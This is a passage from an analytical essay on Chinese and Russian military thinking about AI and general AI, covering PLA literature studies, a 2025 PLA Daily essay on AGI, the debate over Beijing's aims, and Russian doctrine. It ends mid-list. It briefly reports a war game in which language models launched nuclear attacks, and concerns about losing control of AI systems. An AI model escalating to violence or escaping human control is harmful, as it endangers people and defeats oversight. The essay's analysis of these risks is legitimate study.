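Three studies sampled Chinese writing on intelligentized warfare. Pollpeter and Kerrigan wrote *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021) at CNA, an American research organisation that advises the military. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi 2025) is based on more recent newspaper articles. Bresnick read journals and looked for problems.

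| Study | Texts | Period | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollpeter and Kerrigan | 52 articles from six newspapers and similar outlets, 69 per cent of them from *PLA Daily* | October 2017 to December 2020 | What intelligentized warfare is and what it would change |
| Bresnick | 130 journal articles, of which 59 discuss obstacles | 2020 to 2022 | What holds the PLA back |
| Takagi | About 370 articles on military theory in *PLA Daily* | 2023 | What AI could do for the PLA, and its risks |

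Pollpeter and Kerrigan found articles by searching for the Chinese terms for intelligent warfare and military intelligentization, and coded each one by theme. Teamwork between people and machines was a theme in 34 of the 52 articles. Most authors wanted people to stay in charge, especially of strategy, and several cited the Marxist and Maoist teaching that people decide the outcome of wars. A minority thought machines would eventually replace people completely because war would become too fast and complicated for them. One of this minority cited AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

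The authors also disagreed about the consequences. Some thought cheap robots would make war more likely because a government would risk fewer lives and less money. Others thought AI weapons, like nuclear ones, would be destructive enough to discourage war. Some expected faster decisions to favour whichever side struck first. They admitted that AI could fail if it lost power or network links or received corrupted data, and that it could solve only a limited range of problems.

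Pollpeter and Kerrigan searched for those two terms, so their sample probably includes more enthusiasts than a random sample of officers would. Newspaper authors also tend to pass over technical difficulties quickly, as the two researchers acknowledge. The sample ends two years before ChatGPT's release.

Takagi's larger sample comes from the first full year after that release. PLA authors in 2023 expected AI to change battlefield awareness, military decisions, unmanned weapons and operations in the cognitive domain. They also wrote about training, logistics and weapons development. They listed many risks, including biased or unreliable data, malfunctions, enemy manipulation, losing control of a system and escalating a war by accident. Takagi concludes that the PLA knows it may be overestimating AI but still hopes to use it to design new forms of war instead of reacting to those of others.

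The basic idea was therefore stable between 2017 and 2023. PLA authors wanted unmanned forces, faster decisions and influence over the enemy's mind before and after language models became famous. *PLA Daily*'s editors had to approve all the 2023 articles, however, so private opinion may have varied more.

### "Overtaking on the curve"

Many Chinese strategists hope that a new form of war will let China leap ahead of the United States. In 2017, Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, then a senior official of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to "overtake on the curve", a motor-racing image of passing the leader when a bend forces it to slow down. If AI changes how countries fight, America's lead in aircraft carriers and stealth aircraft may matter less, and both sides will start on the new weapons at about the same time.

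Two Taiwanese analysts, Chai Wen-chung and Hsieh Pei-shiue (2024), similarly see a "window of opportunity" for China, but they don't expect it to overtake the United States in military AI soon, partly because of American restrictions on technology. They think the PLA could partly compensate by concentrating on particular kinds of combat or finding new ways to combine its existing equipment.

Liu's hope fits the revolutionary theory of intelligentized warfare much better than the gradual one. If intelligentized warfare grows out of informatized warfare, as the gradual theory holds, the PLA cannot skip the sensors, networks and records that informatized forces need. Most of the obstacles that Chinese experts describe involve requirements like these.

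Bresnick studied these problems using the 59 articles on obstacles. PLA authors wrote 20 of them, and defence industry researchers wrote 16. Most of the experts thought the United States was ahead in military AI. Researchers at Tsinghua University's Laboratory for High Technology wrote that Chinese military AI was "still in its infancy" compared with that of other powers. Bresnick suspects this is an exaggeration.

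Chinese military strategists count data among their main worries. Experts from the Dalian Naval Academy complained that sailors wrote some military data on paper and that hardly anyone digitised it. China has also not fought a war in over four decades, so it has few combat records for training AI. Exercises are a poor substitute because they lack the scale and intensity of battle. Even in a war, confusion and enemy deception would make it hard to label the data correctly. Some authors suggest using methods that learn from small samples, or forming partnerships with companies that have useful data.

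The swarm in the valley would face other problems on their list. China makes many kinds of sensors, but the vice chairman of its sensor industry alliance rated them well below the best foreign ones. Drones produce more video than military networks can carry, and an enemy can jam their links. Underwater drones can barely communicate over long distances. Manufacturers also lack common standards, so one company's drone may be unable to share target data with another's.

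Testing would not remove the uncertainty, because nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face. Some experts doubt that officers will trust recommendations the software cannot explain, and others worry that officers will trust them too much. Several fear that a malfunction or cyberattack could start or widen a war.

The broad models of 2026 have made these experts' view of AI as weak outdated, but their complaints about records, sensors and communication links are probably less so. A better model might learn from fewer examples or handle noisy sensor data, but it would still need a way to communicate with the drones once the enemy started jamming them.

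## Chinese military writing on general AI, and whether Beijing is pursuing it

Few Chinese officers have written about general AI at length in public. The main exception is "Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI", which Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng published in *PLA Daily* on January 21, 2025. They expect general AI to upset ideas about war more than mechanization or informatization did, and they ask whether people could control it. Most other PLA authors write about faster strikes and better logistics. Foreign analysts disagree sharply about whether China's leaders are trying to build general AI.

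### The authors and the page

Rong and Hu both work at the National Defence University's College of Joint Operations. The university reports directly to the Central Military Commission and trains the PLA's most senior commanders. Hu has held the rank of major general and was chief designer of the PLA's first large computer war-gaming system. By 2020 his audio course on the science of war had more than 33 million plays on the PLA's education platform.

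The essay filled an inside page, page 7. It ran in a column on intelligentized warfare that had passed 70 instalments by April 2023, and the state news agency Xinhua reposted it. Given Hu's standing, senior officers probably noticed the essay. But it is tentative, and its authors phrase many of their points as questions.

### More than an "enabling" technology

Rong and Hu reject the view that AI is merely an "enabling" technology. On this view, a language model can make a missile more accurate or help a staff work faster, but it cannot cause a revolution in war. It may even disappoint, as cyberweapons did after many countries placed high hopes in them. Jia and Wang, the civilian scholars who expect AI to change war gradually, hold a version of this view.

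Rong and Hu argue that general AI would differ from narrow AI because it would speed up science and technology as a whole. An army could use it not only to aim its existing missiles but also to develop new ones, and defenses against the enemy's, perhaps within a year. Rong and Hu also expect general AI to react faster and know more than any person, and to give swarms of autonomous weapons an advantage in attack that defenders would struggle to match.

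Their other evidence is weaker. They list what AI already does for armed forces, including intelligence analysis, training and logistics, and say that "enabling" is too small a word for it. But these are all things an enabling technology does, and narrow AI can do them. Their case for a revolution therefore depends on the claim about research, which they assert in one sentence and don't develop.

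Rong and Hu make this shift from today's AI to general AI throughout the essay. They say that general AI "develops rapidly with short iteration cycles", as if it already existed, yet elsewhere they wonder whether it will one day surpass people. Because they count language models as a form of AGI, they can use the record of existing chatbots as evidence about a machine nobody had built. Readers have to check each claim separately to learn what they expect from general AI.

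### Whether general AI would end war or deter it

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars begin when governments misjudge each other's strength or will, which suggests that a machine that judged both accurately might end war. Rong and Hu accept that general AI would prevent some misjudgements, but they reply that not all wars come from misjudgement. They add that people would have little experience with a machine whose reasoning they could not follow, so its users would face a new "artificial intelligence fog" on top of the usual confusion of battle.

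General AI could also make war more likely. Suppose two neighbours both have swarms that could destroy the other's forces in an hour, and neither has a good defence. Even if both would rather have peace, each knows that whoever waits may lose everything, so a false alarm could start a war. Rong and Hu think such an advantage in attack would push countries towards striking first, and that good predictions could make leaders overconfident enough to gamble. In 2020, Jia and Wang expected almost the reverse, because they thought AI would strengthen the great powers' conventional deterrence and help preserve a fragile balance between them.

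Rong and Hu also worry that general AI would spread to weaker countries, because it would be easier to acquire and use than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Countries that had fallen behind might field systems before they were ready. Small and medium-sized states have already rushed to buy drones.

They then ask whether general AI could be the ultimate deterrent, a weapon so powerful that nobody dares use it. They think it would lose much of its power to deter if people kept the authority to fire, but that giving the machine that authority would let it decide who lives and dies. They mention a war game in which language models launched nuclear attacks, and leave the dilemma unresolved. The first claim is doubtful, because nuclear weapons still deter even though people keep the authority to fire them. A human decision would weaken deterrence only if the attack came too fast for anyone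 to make one.

### Whether war would still be war

Rong and Hu take seriously the possibility that machines could do all the fighting, or that a simulation could settle the result in advance, in which case it might seem odd to call the contest a war. Drawing on the historian Yuval Noah Harari, they also imagine general AI winning through language. It could fabricate drone footage, shape public opinion before a conflict and form close relationships with people until the enemy no longer wanted to fight.

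They conclude that the form of war may change but its essence will not, because one side would still be forcing its will on the other. They locate that essence in "human nature", meaning culture, history, behaviour and values, which they think AI could hardly reproduce. They therefore argue that people should not hand ethical and political decisions to a machine, and that AI can be a creative partner but needs human oversight and values.

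One reason Rong and Hu give for keeping AI under human control is that people might misuse it in a moment of passion. But the people who might misuse it are the ones who would control it, so preventing such misuse would require checks on commanders, such as a second officer's approval, as much as checks on machines.

Rong and Hu end their essay by asking whether general AI could rewrite the theory of war. They report that people have fed classic works into language models and received views that were "not without originality". They still doubt that a machine could replace the theorists, because the science of war is also practical and, they say, general AI is incapable of practice. This is hard to reconcile with the editor's definition of AGI as human-level intelligence, since a machine that met it would be able to learn the practical side of war as well as a good colonel can.

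They advise embracing general AI boldly but cautiously, learning to work with it, and guarding against an adversary's use of it in a surprise attack. In the afterword, Ye Chaoyang cites Amara's law, that people overestimate a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Ye writes that people on the path from weak to strong AI repeatedly believe they have covered 90 per cent of the distance, then find they may have barely passed 10 per cent. Ye gives no date but still expects the technology to upset present ideas about war.

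### What most PLA authors write about

Three weeks earlier, *PLA Daily* had printed a more typical article. The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025) summarises the article's argument that AI should help commanders but cannot replace them, because its algorithms limit what it can do and its responses often lack originality. Rong and Hu did find some originality in language models, but they agree that people should stay in charge.

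RAND's *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of what is typical in recent PLA writing. It covers more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025. Its sources are 16 journals that are linked to the PLA or often publish PLA researchers, along with newspaper articles and officers' public statements.

Most of this writing is about "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to hitting it and checking the damage. Researchers want AI to link the steps, combine information from different services, coordinate groups of drones and move data faster. *PLA Daily* carried one or two articles a month on the subject. Two days after publishing the AGI essay, the same column ran one of these articles, on assigning precision strikes to units the way a dispatcher assigns jobs. Logistics was a distant second,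 with writing on automated warehouses, software that predicts when a part will fail, and a proposal for humanoid robots that would carry 3D printers to the front and make spare parts there.

PLA authors still complain of scarce data and of officers who don't understand AI. They also warn of "information cocoons", in which a commander sees only the explanations the software offers. Two of them, Zeng and Li, wrote in 2024 that AI might change the fog of war instead of lifting it, which is close to Rong and Hu's point. But Zeng and Li had in mind an enemy who feeds false signals and maps to the PLA's software, which can happen with narrow AI.

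Wang and colleagues found little about other dangers that worry American analysts, such as AI acting beyond human control, escalation, and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. They suggest that PLA researchers may lack interest, discuss these dangers only in classified or internal journals, or leave them to civilians. However, the AGI essay, which their references do not include, appeared within the period they studied and discusses both escalation and loss of control. Most of the 16 journals, such as *Tactical Missile Technology*, also publish engineering research and are unlikely places for an essay on the causes of war. Even so, one essay is very little compared with the articles on kill chains that appear regularly.

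No military article of similar length on general AI seems to have appeared publicly after the essay, as of early December 2026. PLA writing turned to practical matters, such as how to use models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Some later articles in *PLA Daily* take up individual worries from the essay but not general AI itself. One from March 2025 warns of "AI hallucinations", in which a model makes things up. Another, from May, considers attacks on the computing centres and power plants that AI needs.

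The newspaper responded in the same way to the American and Israeli war against Iran in 2026. According to Liu Zhen's report *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*, a commentary called the war a "turning point" because AI had for the first time played a part in the whole cycle of operations, from analysing intelligence to assessing results. The commentary urged the PLA to speed up its own work on AI, mainly for battlefield awareness, such as systems that identify and track targets, raise alerts and predict the enemy's intentions.

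When PLA engineers write about predicting intent, they often mean a task that does not require general AI. Wang and colleagues list a 2022 patent from the Air Force Engineering University for predicting the "combat intentions" of aircraft with a GRU, a type of neural network that handles sequences such as flight paths. Such a program might distinguish an attack run from a patrol, but it would not identify the enemy's reasons for going to war.

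Chinese civilians discuss general AI more freely than PLA researchers do. In June 2026, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy published a collection in which Lu Chuanying compares Chinese and American paths to AGI and Qi Haotian covers military AI in a separate essay. This split is consistent with the idea that PLA researchers leave general AI to others, but it doesn't prove it.

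### The dispute over Beijing's aims

Analysts who study China's civilian policy disagree about whether Beijing is pursuing general AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, calls the idea of a race between the two countries powerful but misleading in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025). He thinks American companies are racing one another and using fear of Chinese AGI to justify it. Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, agrees that Beijing's policymakers are not focused on it. But Matthew Johnson, writing for the Jamestown Foundation in October 2025, calls the pursuit of AGI a top-priority Party project.

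"Pursuing" general AI can mean funding research in the hope that it eventually succeeds, or sprinting, which means making large sacrifices to get there first. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Chan mainly deny that Beijing is sprinting. Much of Johnson's evidence concerns long-term research, and it could be sound even if Beijing is in no hurry.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on work by Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, describes how American companies used the story of a race with China in advertisements, policy papers and congressional hearings. The companies benefit from this story, which is a good reason to check their claims about China. But those claims could still be true, so the evidence about Beijing's aims has to come from China itself.

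### What the Chinese documents say

Both sides of the debate rely on the same few documents but translate *tongyong rengong zhineng* differently. China's 2017 AI plan uses the phrase once, in a passage on mathematical models and theory. Johnson concludes that the plan made general intelligence a core research target, while Chan considers the reference a passing one. Since the phrase covers one item in a long plan, it shows that officials wanted some research on the subject but gives little indication of its priority.

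A meeting of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, used the phrase in 2023. Chan cites an article in the Party newspaper *People's Daily* to show that the phrase meant only AI that isn't specialised. The article partly supports this reading. It says that general AI is "also known as strong AI", generalises as people do and solves new problems creatively, which is close to human-level intelligence. But its example is a system that combines text, images and speech, and such systems were already on the market. The writer may not have distinguished the two meanings.

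Johnson overstates the evidence that Beijing is pursuing AGI in several places. In June 2025 the industry ministry called for "general large models" alongside models for particular industries. The ministry was contrasting two kinds of language model, but Johnson takes this to mean that AGI had become part of industrial strategy. Johnson also cites a 2023 contest in Inner Mongolia for applications of "general AI", which drew over 120 companies. The organisers must have meant general-purpose AI, because AGI doesn't exist and companies could not have entered applications of it.

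Xi has avoided the term "general AI" in his main speeches on AI. In 2018 he urged scientists to venture into AI's uncharted frontiers, and in April 2025 he told the Politburo to seize the advantage. Johnson argues that such language presupposed general AI, but it could equally refer to improved chips or factory robots.

### The AI+ plan

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI+" plan to promote the use of AI in science, industry, consumption and government. The plan sets targets of 70 per cent use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, with a further milestone in 2035. Chan finds no direct reference to AGI in the plan and compares it with the "Internet+" plan of 2015, which spread an existing technology through the economy.

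Johnson argues that spreading AI and advancing it support each other, and that the State Council "effectively" made applied AGI a national benchmark by relying on agents and large models. The plan itself does not use that term. A factory could meet the 90 per cent target with agents that companies sold in 2025, so the targets don't require general AI. They also don't rule out that Beijing is pursuing it, because a government can promote today's software and fund research on its successor at the same time.

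The plan puts science first among its priorities, which is better evidence for Johnson's view. Li Chongyi and colleagues, writing about the plan on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, quote Zhang Jin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who believes that using AI in research will help drive AI towards AGI. However, Zhang is interpreting the plan and did not issue it.

Beijing's Five-Year Plan of March 2026, published a month after Chan's essay, itself calls for exploring paths to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) describes it as the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. That is true only if the same phrase in the 2017 plan meant something else or was too minor to count. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), which reviews all 30 of the plan's mentions of AI, considers the clause notable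 but cautious, since "exploring pathways" implies neither a date nor a preferred method. Janes describes the plan's military aims as centred on intelligentized warfare, unmanned systems and networks. Chan knew of the plan when he testified to Congress in April, and he kept to his view.

The clause weakens the claim that Beijing ignores general AI, but it gives little support to the claim that Beijing is rushing to develop it. A government in a hurry would normally set a deadline or a budget, as Beijing did for the spread of AI.

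### Companies and state laboratories

Chinese executives are clearer about their own aims. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that "our destination is AGI", using the English abbreviation. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that the final goal was self-improving superintelligence. Johnson treats Wu's speech as a sign of what the Party-state believes. Chan finds such statements puzzling because the companies talk about AGI much more than the government does.

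An executive's speech is evidence about the company, and sometimes only about its marketing. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian advises anyone studying the subject to be clear about which people they are discussing and what those people mean by AGI. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work". AI that only met this definition would fall short of Wu's superintelligence, but it would still matter a great deal to an army.

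The line between company and state is also becoming less clear. Asia Society reports that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, and that its value rests partly on an expectation of state support. If officials helped to set DeepSeek's research goals, Liang's aim would be partly theirs, but ownership alone doesn't show that they do. The Wire China argued in 2026 that two new Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, had surprised people who mistook Beijing's interest in using AI for a lack of interest in frontier AI. That is a fair criticism of anyone who underrated the companies, but their success doesn't show what the government wants.

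State laboratories are better evidence for Johnson's view, because their purpose doesn't depend on a translation. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened in 2020, with support from the city and two national ministries, to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of people. Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) find in *Wuhan's AI Development* that China's top state-funded institutes are exploring ways to reach AGI by giving AI a body and letting it learn from its surroundings. Their colleagues at CSET accept that China leads the United States in spreading AI through society, but deny that it has given up on AGI. These laboratories show that public money goes to research on general AI, but it is much harder to find out how much goes there compared with ordinary AI.

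### What would settle it

A secret programme could make all these documents misleading. Chan thinks one is unlikely, because officials and state laboratories speak openly of general AI and Beijing lets company founders do the same. He also proposes three signs of such a programme that would be hard to hide.

| Sign | What a sprint would look like | What Chan saw in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips | Buying as many of Nvidia's H200 AI chips as possible | Limited imports, to protect Chinese chipmakers |
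| Computing power | The state takes over companies' data centres | A slow project to link scattered centres |
| Publication | The best models become secret | Leading laboratories still release theirs |

These signs are more useful than speeches because each would require Beijing to give something up. The most telling may be whether Chinese laboratories keep publishing their models. They earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, according to Asia Society, so closing off their models would be expensive. DeepSeek still plans to publish its models.

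However, the signs are most useful for detecting a sprint in which a country trains ever larger language models on ever more chips. A laboratory that hoped to reach general AI through robots or by imitating the brain might need fewer chips and attract less notice. The decision on Nvidia's chips is also ambiguous, because a government that expected a long contest and feared that Washington would cut off supplies might limit imports to help its own chipmakers grow. In his testimony, Chan compares China's drive to make its own chips to the Manhattan Project, but that drive would support the production of phones, cars and missiles as well as work on general AI.

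Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether Beijing's choices reflect its goals or its limited resources. Alibaba plans to spend about $53 billion on AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. A government with so much less computing power might prefer efficient models and widespread use even if it wanted general AI. If China gained plenty of good chips, Chan's view would look much stronger if it still spread them among factories and hospitals, and Johnson's would look much stronger if it concentrated them on a single training project.

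The largest gap in the evidence concerns the armed forces. In a June 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that he had no view into China's defence sector, and Chan's three signs and Johnson's documents reveal little about it. Wang and colleagues recommend watching the PLA's exercises, contracts and transfers of staff to civilian AI projects. They also suggest a reason why the PLA might want more capable AI. It has long complained of the "five incapables", a list of things its officers struggle to do, including judging a situation, understanding a superior's intent and handling surprises. Narrow programs can help with parts of these tasks, but officers who cannot handle surprises need help with problems that nobody foresaw.

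Contracts would be better evidence than *PLA Daily* essays of whether the PLA wants general AI. If the PLA asked suppliers for a system that could plan a campaign in an unfamiliar theatre, and tested it on problems its makers had never seen, that would be strong evidence that it did. An order for a *tongyong* model to summarise supply reports would not be, even if *tongyong* is translated as "general".

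## Russian military writing on weak and strong AI

Russian military authors mostly see AI as a better way to do what the military's command computers already do. They write much less than Chinese authors about a new form of war. When they discuss strong AI, they usually treat it as a distant possibility or a danger. Major General Vasily Burenok, the best-known Russian theorist of military AI, argued in 2021 that it made no sense to build a machine with a person's range of abilities. Russia's main official documents on strong AI are civilian.

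### From automated control to AI

At an air-defence post, for example, an automated control system (ASU) takes tracks from radar stations and works out each aircraft's speed, height and course. It then applies rules that engineers wrote in advance. One rule might rank a fast, low aircraft heading for a city above a slow one flying away, and another might assign each target to the nearest battery with missiles left. Within seconds the duty officer has a ranked list to approve or change.

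A computer that ranks air targets by fixed rules is quick and predictable, but it can handle only what its engineers foresaw. If the enemy starts sending slow propeller drones that the rules place at the bottom of the list, they stay there until somebody rewrites the rules, even if they hit a fuel depot every night. A program that learned from each raid could move the drones up the list without new instructions.

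According to Puranen and Kukkola, Russian theorists expect AI to make decisions from incomplete information while the situation keeps changing, conditions in which fixed rules fail. They also hope that AI will supply existing control systems with more reliable and timely information through a network for the armed forces called the "Unified Information Space". AI is therefore the next stage in a long effort to automate command, and most Russian authors give it a supporting role under the commander.

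The Soviet Union also experimented with machines that learn. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russia Capitalizes on Development of Artificial Intelligence in Its Military Strategy* traces this work to 1962, when a physics institute in Zelenograd, near Moscow, began projects on artificial neural networks, mainly to improve air and missile defence. Military research on AI stopped after the Soviet collapse and resumed only after 2014.

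### Burenok's test

Burenok once headed the defence ministry's 46th Central Research Institute, which studies how to develop and buy weapons. By 2021 he was president of the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences. He considers intuition, adaptability and self-learning the defining qualities of an AI system.

The tank-finding program would probably fail a strict reading of this test. It learned from labelled pictures, but if its makers freeze it before delivery, it cannot learn in service or adjust to new camouflage. The fuel-planning agent does better because it adapts when a bridge closes. Intuition is the hardest of the three qualities to check, since an officer cannot easily tell whether a machine's good answer came from intuition or calculation. The test separates AI from automation, and a system that does only one job could pass it. Burenok would class many programs that count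 as AI under American law as automation.

Burenok developed the argument in an April 2021 article in *Voyennaya Mysl*. Fink (2021) reviewed the article for the NATO Defense College in *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare*. Burenok complained of a "fashionable tendency" in Russia to call any object with simple programming AI. He feared that this confusion would draw developers away from true AI, which is far harder to build than the most complex control system. He described AI as a computer's ability to make decisions much as a person does in varied and rapidly changing situations, and to improve its own software when it meets a situation its programmers did not provide for.

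But Burenok expected AI systems, like automated systems, to handle a narrow set of tasks rather than the range a person can. Building one for a wide range of tasks "makes no sense", he wrote, because such a system would take too much labour to build and would work less efficiently.

The point about labour was reasonable in 2021, when engineers usually trained a separate program for each job. It is much weaker now because a company can develop a broad language model once, and a headquarters can then use it to translate documents, plan supplies and write software, as the Pentagon does through GenAI.mil. The point about efficiency is more convincing today, since a small program on a drone can spot tanks without a data centre or a radio link.

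Burenok also thought weapons would be easier to automate than command, because a weapon's task is more limited. In combat, he wrote, "similar situations do not repeat themselves", so nobody can write an algorithm for every decision a commander might face. Automation could therefore only prepare information for the commander. This is a good argument against relying on fixed rules, but it is hard to reconcile with his case for narrow systems, because a machine that could cope with unfamiliar situations would need much of the flexibility associated with strong AI.

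He listed five problems that developers in Russia and elsewhere still had to solve:

- collecting and structuring knowledge about political and military threats;
- modelling how people reason in combat;
- letting people and machines talk in ordinary language, including informal orders given under mortal danger;
- planning and controlling combat with information from many different sources;
- training systems while they are in use, so that they accumulate skills.

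Language models have since made great progress on ordinary conversation. Progress has been slower on learning while in service, which depends on long-term memory. Burenok ended by warning that designers who let even the most perfect system plan its own behaviour and change its own algorithms are taking "a very risky path".

### What the civilian strategies say

Russia's 2019 national AI strategy defines strong AI as able to solve various problems "like a person" and makes it a goal of basic research. In CSET's translation, the research priorities include simulating how a bee swarm or an ant hill makes decisions, and developing machines that teach themselves and machines that break difficult tasks into parts. The strategy sets no date for strong AI and warns that it may have negative social consequences.

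Russia's AI strategy is civilian in origin and content. Putin asked Sberbank, the country's largest bank, to prepare it, and Bendett (2019), in *Sneak Preview*, found that the draft focused on science, academia and healthcare. The strategy's goals include national security, alongside public well-being and a competitive economy. Yet one of its principles forbids using AI to harm people intentionally, which would rule out any weapons programme. The strategy also allows officials to delegate some decisions to AI, but not in state functions that protect the public and the nation.

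Putin approved a revised version of Russia's AI development strategy in February 2024, with about 40 pages of amendments. When he announced it in November 2023, he put research on generative AI and large language models first, according to Interfax's *Putin to endorse AI development strategy shortly*. DataGuidance reports that the revision defines both strong AI and large generative models.

Evgeny Osadchuk (2025) writes, in a journal article on how scientists can use AI, that the revised strategy provides for creating the conditions in which strong AI could emerge. Osadchuk works for Digital Economy, an organisation whose working group took part in the revision. He describes strong AI as a hypothetical system that could solve any task a person can and adapt to new conditions by itself. "Any task" is a stricter standard than the 2019 wording, "various problems". He calls strong AI an ideal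 that remains out of reach, and the uses he describes for it are in research, including the humanities.

Russian institutions also use "strong AI" loosely. ITMO University hosts a research centre named "Strong Artificial Intelligence in Industry". Osadchuk says its work includes using computer vision to count the windows and advertisements on buildings, and calculating the properties of underground reservoirs about ten times faster. These are narrow tasks, so readers can infer little about a Russian project's abilities from "strong AI" in its name, as with "super intelligence" in a Pentagon press release.

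### Putin's remarks and the defence ministry's concept

Putin made his most famous statement on AI in September 2017, before either strategy existed, when he said that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. He did not distinguish weak from strong AI, so the remark is poor evidence that he had general AI in mind. The French scholar Julian Nocetti, whom Puranen and Kukkola cite, thinks Putin was responding to China's national AI plan of that summer. In 2020 Putin called AI a military priority for countering American and NATO advantages.

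Putin spoke about strong AI in a commercial setting, the annual AI Journey conference in Moscow, in December 2024. Before his speech he toured an exhibition on generative AI with German Gref, the head of Sberbank, and staff showed him the bank's GigaChat products, according to the transcript, President of Russia's *AI Journey international conference* (2024). Official policy has kept this civilian emphasis since. In February 2026 Putin created a presidential commission on AI, whose field is the economy, the social sphere and public administration, according to the decree quoted in Business Magazine's *Putin Signs Decree Establishing Commission on AI Technology Development* (2026). Neither Putin nor Andrei Belousov, the defence minister, seems to have publicly made strong AI a military goal in 2025 or 2026.

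The defence ministry has its own policy, the 2022 concept for using AI in the armed forces, but has not published the text. Outsiders know roughly what it covers, but not whether it mentions strong AI.

The ministry's other actions at the time suggest that it wanted AI for specific tasks. In 2021 officials made AI a priority of the state armament programme for 2027 to 2033. In August 2022 the ministry created a department for AI in weapons production. A year later it announced that it was working on more than 500 AI projects and planned to finish 222 of them by the end of 2023, Eurasia Daily Monitor reports. Projects that the ministry expected to finish within months were probably not attempts at general AI. A 2021 article in *Voyennaya Mysl* listed similarly concrete uses, such as air defence, electronic warfare and training simulators.

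### The claim of a five- to fifteen-fold gain

Some Russian officers claim that AI could make weapons five to fifteen times as effective. Puranen and Kukkola attribute the figure to Colonel General Vladimir Zarudnitsky, head of the General Staff Academy, writing in 2021, and to a 2023 article on strike aircraft by Oleg Ermolin, Nikolai Zubov and Mikhail Fomin. Puranen and Kukkola do not explain how the figure was calculated.

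"Effective" could refer to several things, so it matters which one is measured. If AI cut the time from spotting a target to firing from thirty minutes to three, an artillery battery would respond ten times as fast. But it would not destroy ten times as many targets unless it had enough shells and the enemy kept presenting targets.

The form of the claim fits the way Russian staffs compare armies, which they call the "correlation of forces". In a simple version, a planner multiplies the number of each type of weapon, *n*, by a coefficient for its quality, *q*, and adds up the results:

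*strength* = *n*₁*q*₁ + *n*₂*q*₂ + …

Suppose one side has 20 strike aircraft and the other has 150 of the same quality, so with *q* at 1 the scores are 20 and 150. If AI makes the smaller fleet five times as effective, its score rises to 100, still below 150. At fifteen times, its score is 300, twice its opponent's. The claimed range is too wide to plan with because it includes both inferiority and a large advantage. If both sides gain the same improvement, the ratio between them stays at its original value.

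Treating AI as a force multiplier appeals to a country with less money than its rivals, because software could make its existing weapons more effective. Puranen and Kukkola find that Russian authors seldom explicitly call AI an asymmetric response, but that their writing implies a fairly small investment in it could neutralise an opponent's military power. The multiplier view also suits institutes that advise on procurement, since they can compare the cost of adding AI with the cost of buying more aircraft.

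But each coefficient has to belong to a weapon, so this sum has no obvious place for an AI that plans the whole campaign or designs a new kind of aircraft. An analyst who thinks about AI this way can easily leave out general AI without having decided that it is impossible.

### Puranen and Kukkola's comparison with China

Puranen and Kukkola compared Russian and Chinese texts from January 2014 to October 2024. They found the Russian texts mainly through East View, a database of Russian military periodicals, and added foreign-policy journals, laws, official statements and news reports. The Chinese texts were books, academic articles, and commentary from military magazines and newspapers. They coded references to AI, grouped them by theme, and condensed the themes into "core assumptions", the shared beliefs that underlie each country's view of war. They identified seven for Russia and six for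 China, which the table matches roughly by subject.

| Subject | Russian assumption | Chinese assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Command | AI improves command and control | AI transforms the systems that link sensors, weapons and commanders |
| Robots | Robots fill the battlefield | Unmanned and autonomous weapons do more of the fighting |
| Information | Information superiority decides wars | War moves into the mind, and supremacy of intelligence becomes central |
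| Military power | AI brings a revolutionary change in its quality | AI transforms its nature and gives China a chance to leap ahead |
| Cost | AI is an asymmetric answer to stronger opponents | |
| Deterrence | AI affects strategic stability | |
| Sovereignty | A great power needs its own AI | |
| Organisation | | Small mixed groups of people and machines replace traditional units |
| Scope of war | | Economic, cyber and psychological attacks blur war and peace |

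The lists overlap a good deal, but Puranen and Kukkola conclude that Russian authors see AI as an important new tool within the high-technology warfare they already know, while Chinese authors expect it to produce a new form of war. Chinese authors also look further ahead and foresee commanders and machines thinking as one system, an idea Russians do not usually endorse. Russians tend to fit AI into older theories of information warfare and deterrence, and more often see it as a threat than as an opportunity.

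Puranen and Kukkola do not report how many texts they read or how many authors held each assumption, so readers cannot tell whether an assumption reflects a consensus or a vocal minority. Their Chinese sample also includes whole books on future war, which leave more room for grand visions than a ten-page article in an armaments journal. The fifth Russian assumption, that AI brings a revolutionary change in military power, is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that Russians see AI only as a tool.

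### Russian authors on strong AI

Some Russian authors make larger claims than the study's conclusion suggests. In his April 2021 article, Burenok wrote that AI could radically change armed struggle and "the whole essence of power confrontation between states". He did not think this would require machines as broadly capable as humans, but most people would expect a smaller change from a tool.

He discussed strong AI directly later that year, in Burenok's *Problems of Using Artificial Intelligence Systems in Military Affairs* (2021), which grew out of a talk at the defence ministry's Army-2021 forum. The article sets out eight legal and social problems with military AI, and five of them involve strong AI:

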